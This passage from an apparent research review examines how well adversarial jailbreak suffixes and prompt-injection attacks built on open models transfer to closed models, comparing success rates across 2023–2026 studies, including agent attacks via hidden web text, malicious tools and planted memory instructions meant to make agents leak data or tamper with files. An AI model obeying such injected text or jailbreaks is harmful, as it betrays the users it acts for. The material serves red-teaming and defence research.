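Claude 2's rate of 2.1% adds little support for this explanation. Vicuna did not learn from Claude 2 or the older Claude Instant 1, yet the four suffixes together succeeded on Claude Instant 1 slightly more often than on GPT-4. Most of the gap between the two Claude models must therefore come from something that changed between them, most likely stronger safety training.

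Zou and colleagues also suspected that a content filter had lowered Claude's figures. The filter appeared to screen messages in Claude's chat interface but not in the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model. They controlled the randomness of Claude's replies, which suggests that they tested it through the API. If so, this filter cannot explain the 2.1%.

They tried once to test the idea directly. Suffixes built on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's replies succeeded more often, on average across a set of closed models, than suffixes built on other surrogates. But if the explanation is right, the improvement should appear on Claude in particular, and an average over several targets cannot show that. Angell and colleagues later found that a surrogate becomes more useful after learning to imitate its target, which makes the explanation more plausible but does not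 show that it accounts for the 2023 results.

### Jailbreak tests from 2025 and 2026

Most later studies try one attack from one set of surrogates, so it is hard to tell what the surrogate contributed. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *TrapSuffix* by running the same attack on three open-weight models and trying the resulting suffixes on the same three closed models. They used 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The paper proposes a defence and also reports suffixes built on defended surrogates, which the table below omits.

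In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small neural network on 1,686 GCG suffixes to produce new ones in bulk. They tried 100 suffixes on each request and counted the request as a success if a safety classifier judged any of the replies harmful. *TAO-Attack* (2026) instead reports results for one suffix used on every request.

*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) and its successor, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, replace GCG with a search for prompts that read like ordinary language. They accept any reply with the intended meaning instead of aiming for a reply with a fixed opening.

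| Study | Surrogates | GPT-3.5 | Newer closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 14% | GPT-4.1 mini: 11%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 20% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | GPT-4.1 mini: 4%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 22% |
| Du and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 2% | GPT-4.1 mini: 3%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1% |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna 7B | 82% | Low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models |
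| Rajput and Subramanyam | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 | 99% | GPT-4o: 45% |
| *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* | Open models including DeepSeek and Llama 3 | 82.5% | GPT-4 Turbo: 20% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | Vicuna 7B | Not reported | GPT-4.1: 46.7%; GPT-5: 18.7% |

The success rates of optimized text on GPT-3.5 range from 2% to 99%, partly because the number of tries differs. When Rajput and Subramanyam tested Llama 2 13B, an open model, one suffix succeeded on 5% of requests, 25 suffixes on 73% and 100 suffixes on 96%. If each try had an independent 5% chance, 25 tries would succeed 72% of the time and 100 tries 99%, so repetition accounts for nearly all of the increase. If tries on GPT-4o are also independent, an average success rate as low as 0.6% per suffix could produce the reported 45%.

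The measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) scored one suffix attack on the open model ChatGLM2 in two ways. The attack succeeded 62.5% of the time when any reply without refusal wording counted, but only 21.0% when a second language model had to classify the reply as harmful. The choice of requests can also change the rate. The 20% on GPT-4 Turbo in the table rose to 69% for requests that came with background context.

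GPT-3.5 was usually easier to jailbreak than the newer OpenAI models in the same study. One exception is *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), in which transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. GCG had succeeded only 9% of the time on the open model Llama 2, so an attack that rarely works on an open model can work more often on a closed one.

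These results weaken the claim that Vicuna's attacks transferred because it was trained on ChatGPT. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, Vicuna was the worst of the three surrogates for attacking GPT-3.5, the model on which it should have had the greatest advantage. Its suffix in *TAO-Attack* did much better on GPT-3.5 than on other closed models, as the claim predicts. But other surrogates produced equally successful attacks on GPT-3.5, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was easy to attack.

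One result suggests the opposite. Rajput and Subramanyam's baseline, an earlier suffix generator, succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o when trained on suffixes built on Llama 2. Adding suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco raised this to 22%. The gain could come from Vicuna's link to ChatGPT or from a more varied set of surrogates. Rajput and Subramanyam's own generator reached 45% without using Vicuna or Guanaco.

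### Text that targets AI agents

Prompt injection is a related attack on AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email on a person's behalf. The attacker hides text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Researchers can often check directly whether the agent carried out the instructions, for example by checking if it sent an email.

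*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection. It built injections on the open-weight Qwen3-4B and selected 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal for which the attack had worked on that model. This selection avoids a problem in Meade and colleagues' work on jailbreaks, where many suffixes had failed even on the surrogate model.

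| Target | Injection built for one task | Injection built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The attack transferred to much larger models in the same family but hardly at all to other companies' models. Part of the reason is that GPT-5 is hard to attack by any method. Hofer and colleagues also used a method that repeatedly rewrites an injection based on the target's responses. Even when run directly against GPT-5, it succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B.

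In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents through malicious tools. They used language models to write and refine a tool's name, description and output, guided by the behavior of an agent running on the open-weight GLM-4.6. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model found that the agent had fully carried out the attacker's goal. Averaged over three goals, the success rate was 74.4% on GLM-4.6 and 24.5% across four other models. The rates on the two closed models among those four were 30.5% for Qwen3-Max and 7.3% for GPT-5.

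The two parts of this attack transferred very differently to GPT-5. The model used the malicious tool in 65% to 76% of tasks, so the tool's description was still persuasive. But it never leaked the user's data or tampered with their files, which were the attacker's goals. The attack also derailed the model's reasoning in 22% of tasks. Adversarial images show a similar contrast between errors of perception and jailbreaks.

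Attacks can transfer much better between models from the same company. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory for use in a later conversation. The attack prompts were developed on GPT-5 mini, which is closed, so this does not test transfer from an open surrogate. When the agent retrieved its memories by searching stored text, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 70% on GPT-5. With the Mem0 memory system, they succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 0% on GPT-5.

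### Why a deployed service is a poor test

An attack's success rate against a commercial service depends on the service's filters as well as its model. In tests on open models, Du and colleagues found that GCG suffixes jailbroke Vicuna 13B for 71% of requests. The rate fell to 25% when a separate model, Llama Guard, screened the requests first, and to 0% when WildGuard did, although Vicuna's gradients were the same in all three cases. The filters also reduced the success rates of some attacks much more than others, so they could change which attack appears to transfer best.

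The provider's hidden instructions can also affect whether an attack transfers. Zou and colleagues point out that a chatbot receives the user's words inside a longer prompt containing the provider's text. A suffix that works inside the surrogate's prompt may fail inside another, even if the underlying models are similar. *Trojan Hippo Bench* shows how much a model's surroundings can matter. Changing only the memory system moved the success rate for GPT-5 between 0% and 70%.

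Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Zou and colleagues tested dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many later papers refer only to "GPT-3.5 Turbo", so their results may come from different versions. Even a small change could stop an attack. Du and colleagues' defence adds about 16 megabytes of trained parameters to a model. Suffixes built on each of their three undefended surrogates succeeded 0% of the time on the defended version of the same model.

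Publishing an attack may make it less effective. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing, and warned readers that the examples in the paper would probably stop working. A provider can train later models to refuse inputs like the published ones. GCG suffixes may then fail on a new model because its developer knew about GCG, in which case the failure is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an unfamiliar attack.

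These problems mostly make failures hard to interpret. A harmful reply that the model rarely gives without the suffix is still good evidence of transfer, but researchers may choose which successes to show. Zou and colleagues reported the better of two Vicuna suffixes, and the Claude 2 reply they displayed came from a conversation that someone had first prepared by hand. Papers that introduce an attack also tend to lead with the targets where it worked best.

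### Which rules failed and which remain untested

None of these studies varied only a surrogate's regularization to test the central claim of the surrogate rule. Du and colleagues came closest, though unintentionally, with a defence designed to make the surrogate's loss more rugged. Under the rule, suffixes from the defended surrogates should transfer less well. With the defence, the average success rate on the three closed models fell from 15% to 11% for suffixes from Llama 3, stayed at 10% for those from Qwen 2.5 and rose from 2% to 4% for those from Vicuna.

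These changes amount to a few requests in every hundred. The defence also steers the attacker's search towards particular tokens, which could itself affect transfer, and the researchers did not measure loss variance. The mixed result is therefore weak evidence for or against the rule. Zou and colleagues found more direct support for the reasoning behind the rule. As they optimized a suffix, its success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse. We would expect this if the later steps exploited quirks of the surrogates.

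The idea that some model families are better surrogates failed as a general guide. In one study, Vicuna produced almost no successful attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, but in another, a different attack that used Vicuna succeeded on 46.7% of requests to GPT-4.1. The targets and judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of attack can matter more than the surrogate's family. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that attacks transfer well when the surrogate and target come from the same family, at least for the Qwen models and for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.

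*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* also reports a result on open models that the classical derivation does not predict. Prompts found by searching with Llama 2 7B itself jailbroke that model for 30% of requests, while prompts found with Vicuna 7B jailbroke it for 100%. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 2 giving high probability to very few continuations, which left their search with few candidates. A permissive surrogate may therefore be more useful than direct access to the target, whether or not the surrogate is smoother.

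The alignment rule remains untested on closed models, whose gradients outsiders cannot measure. Gradients may also matter less for text than for images. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided choice of tokens with random choices and kept the rest of the method the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the original. If a model's own gradients do not help to find an attack on it, the direction of another model's gradients may not predict transfer well. The test covered only two kinds of agent task, so gradients may still matter more in jailbreaks.

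The target rule is untested for the same reason. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most of the transferred text, but safety training or filters could explain that just as well as small gradients. The resistance may not extend to the providers' current models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. None of these text attacks was tried on them, and adversarial images have fooled both.
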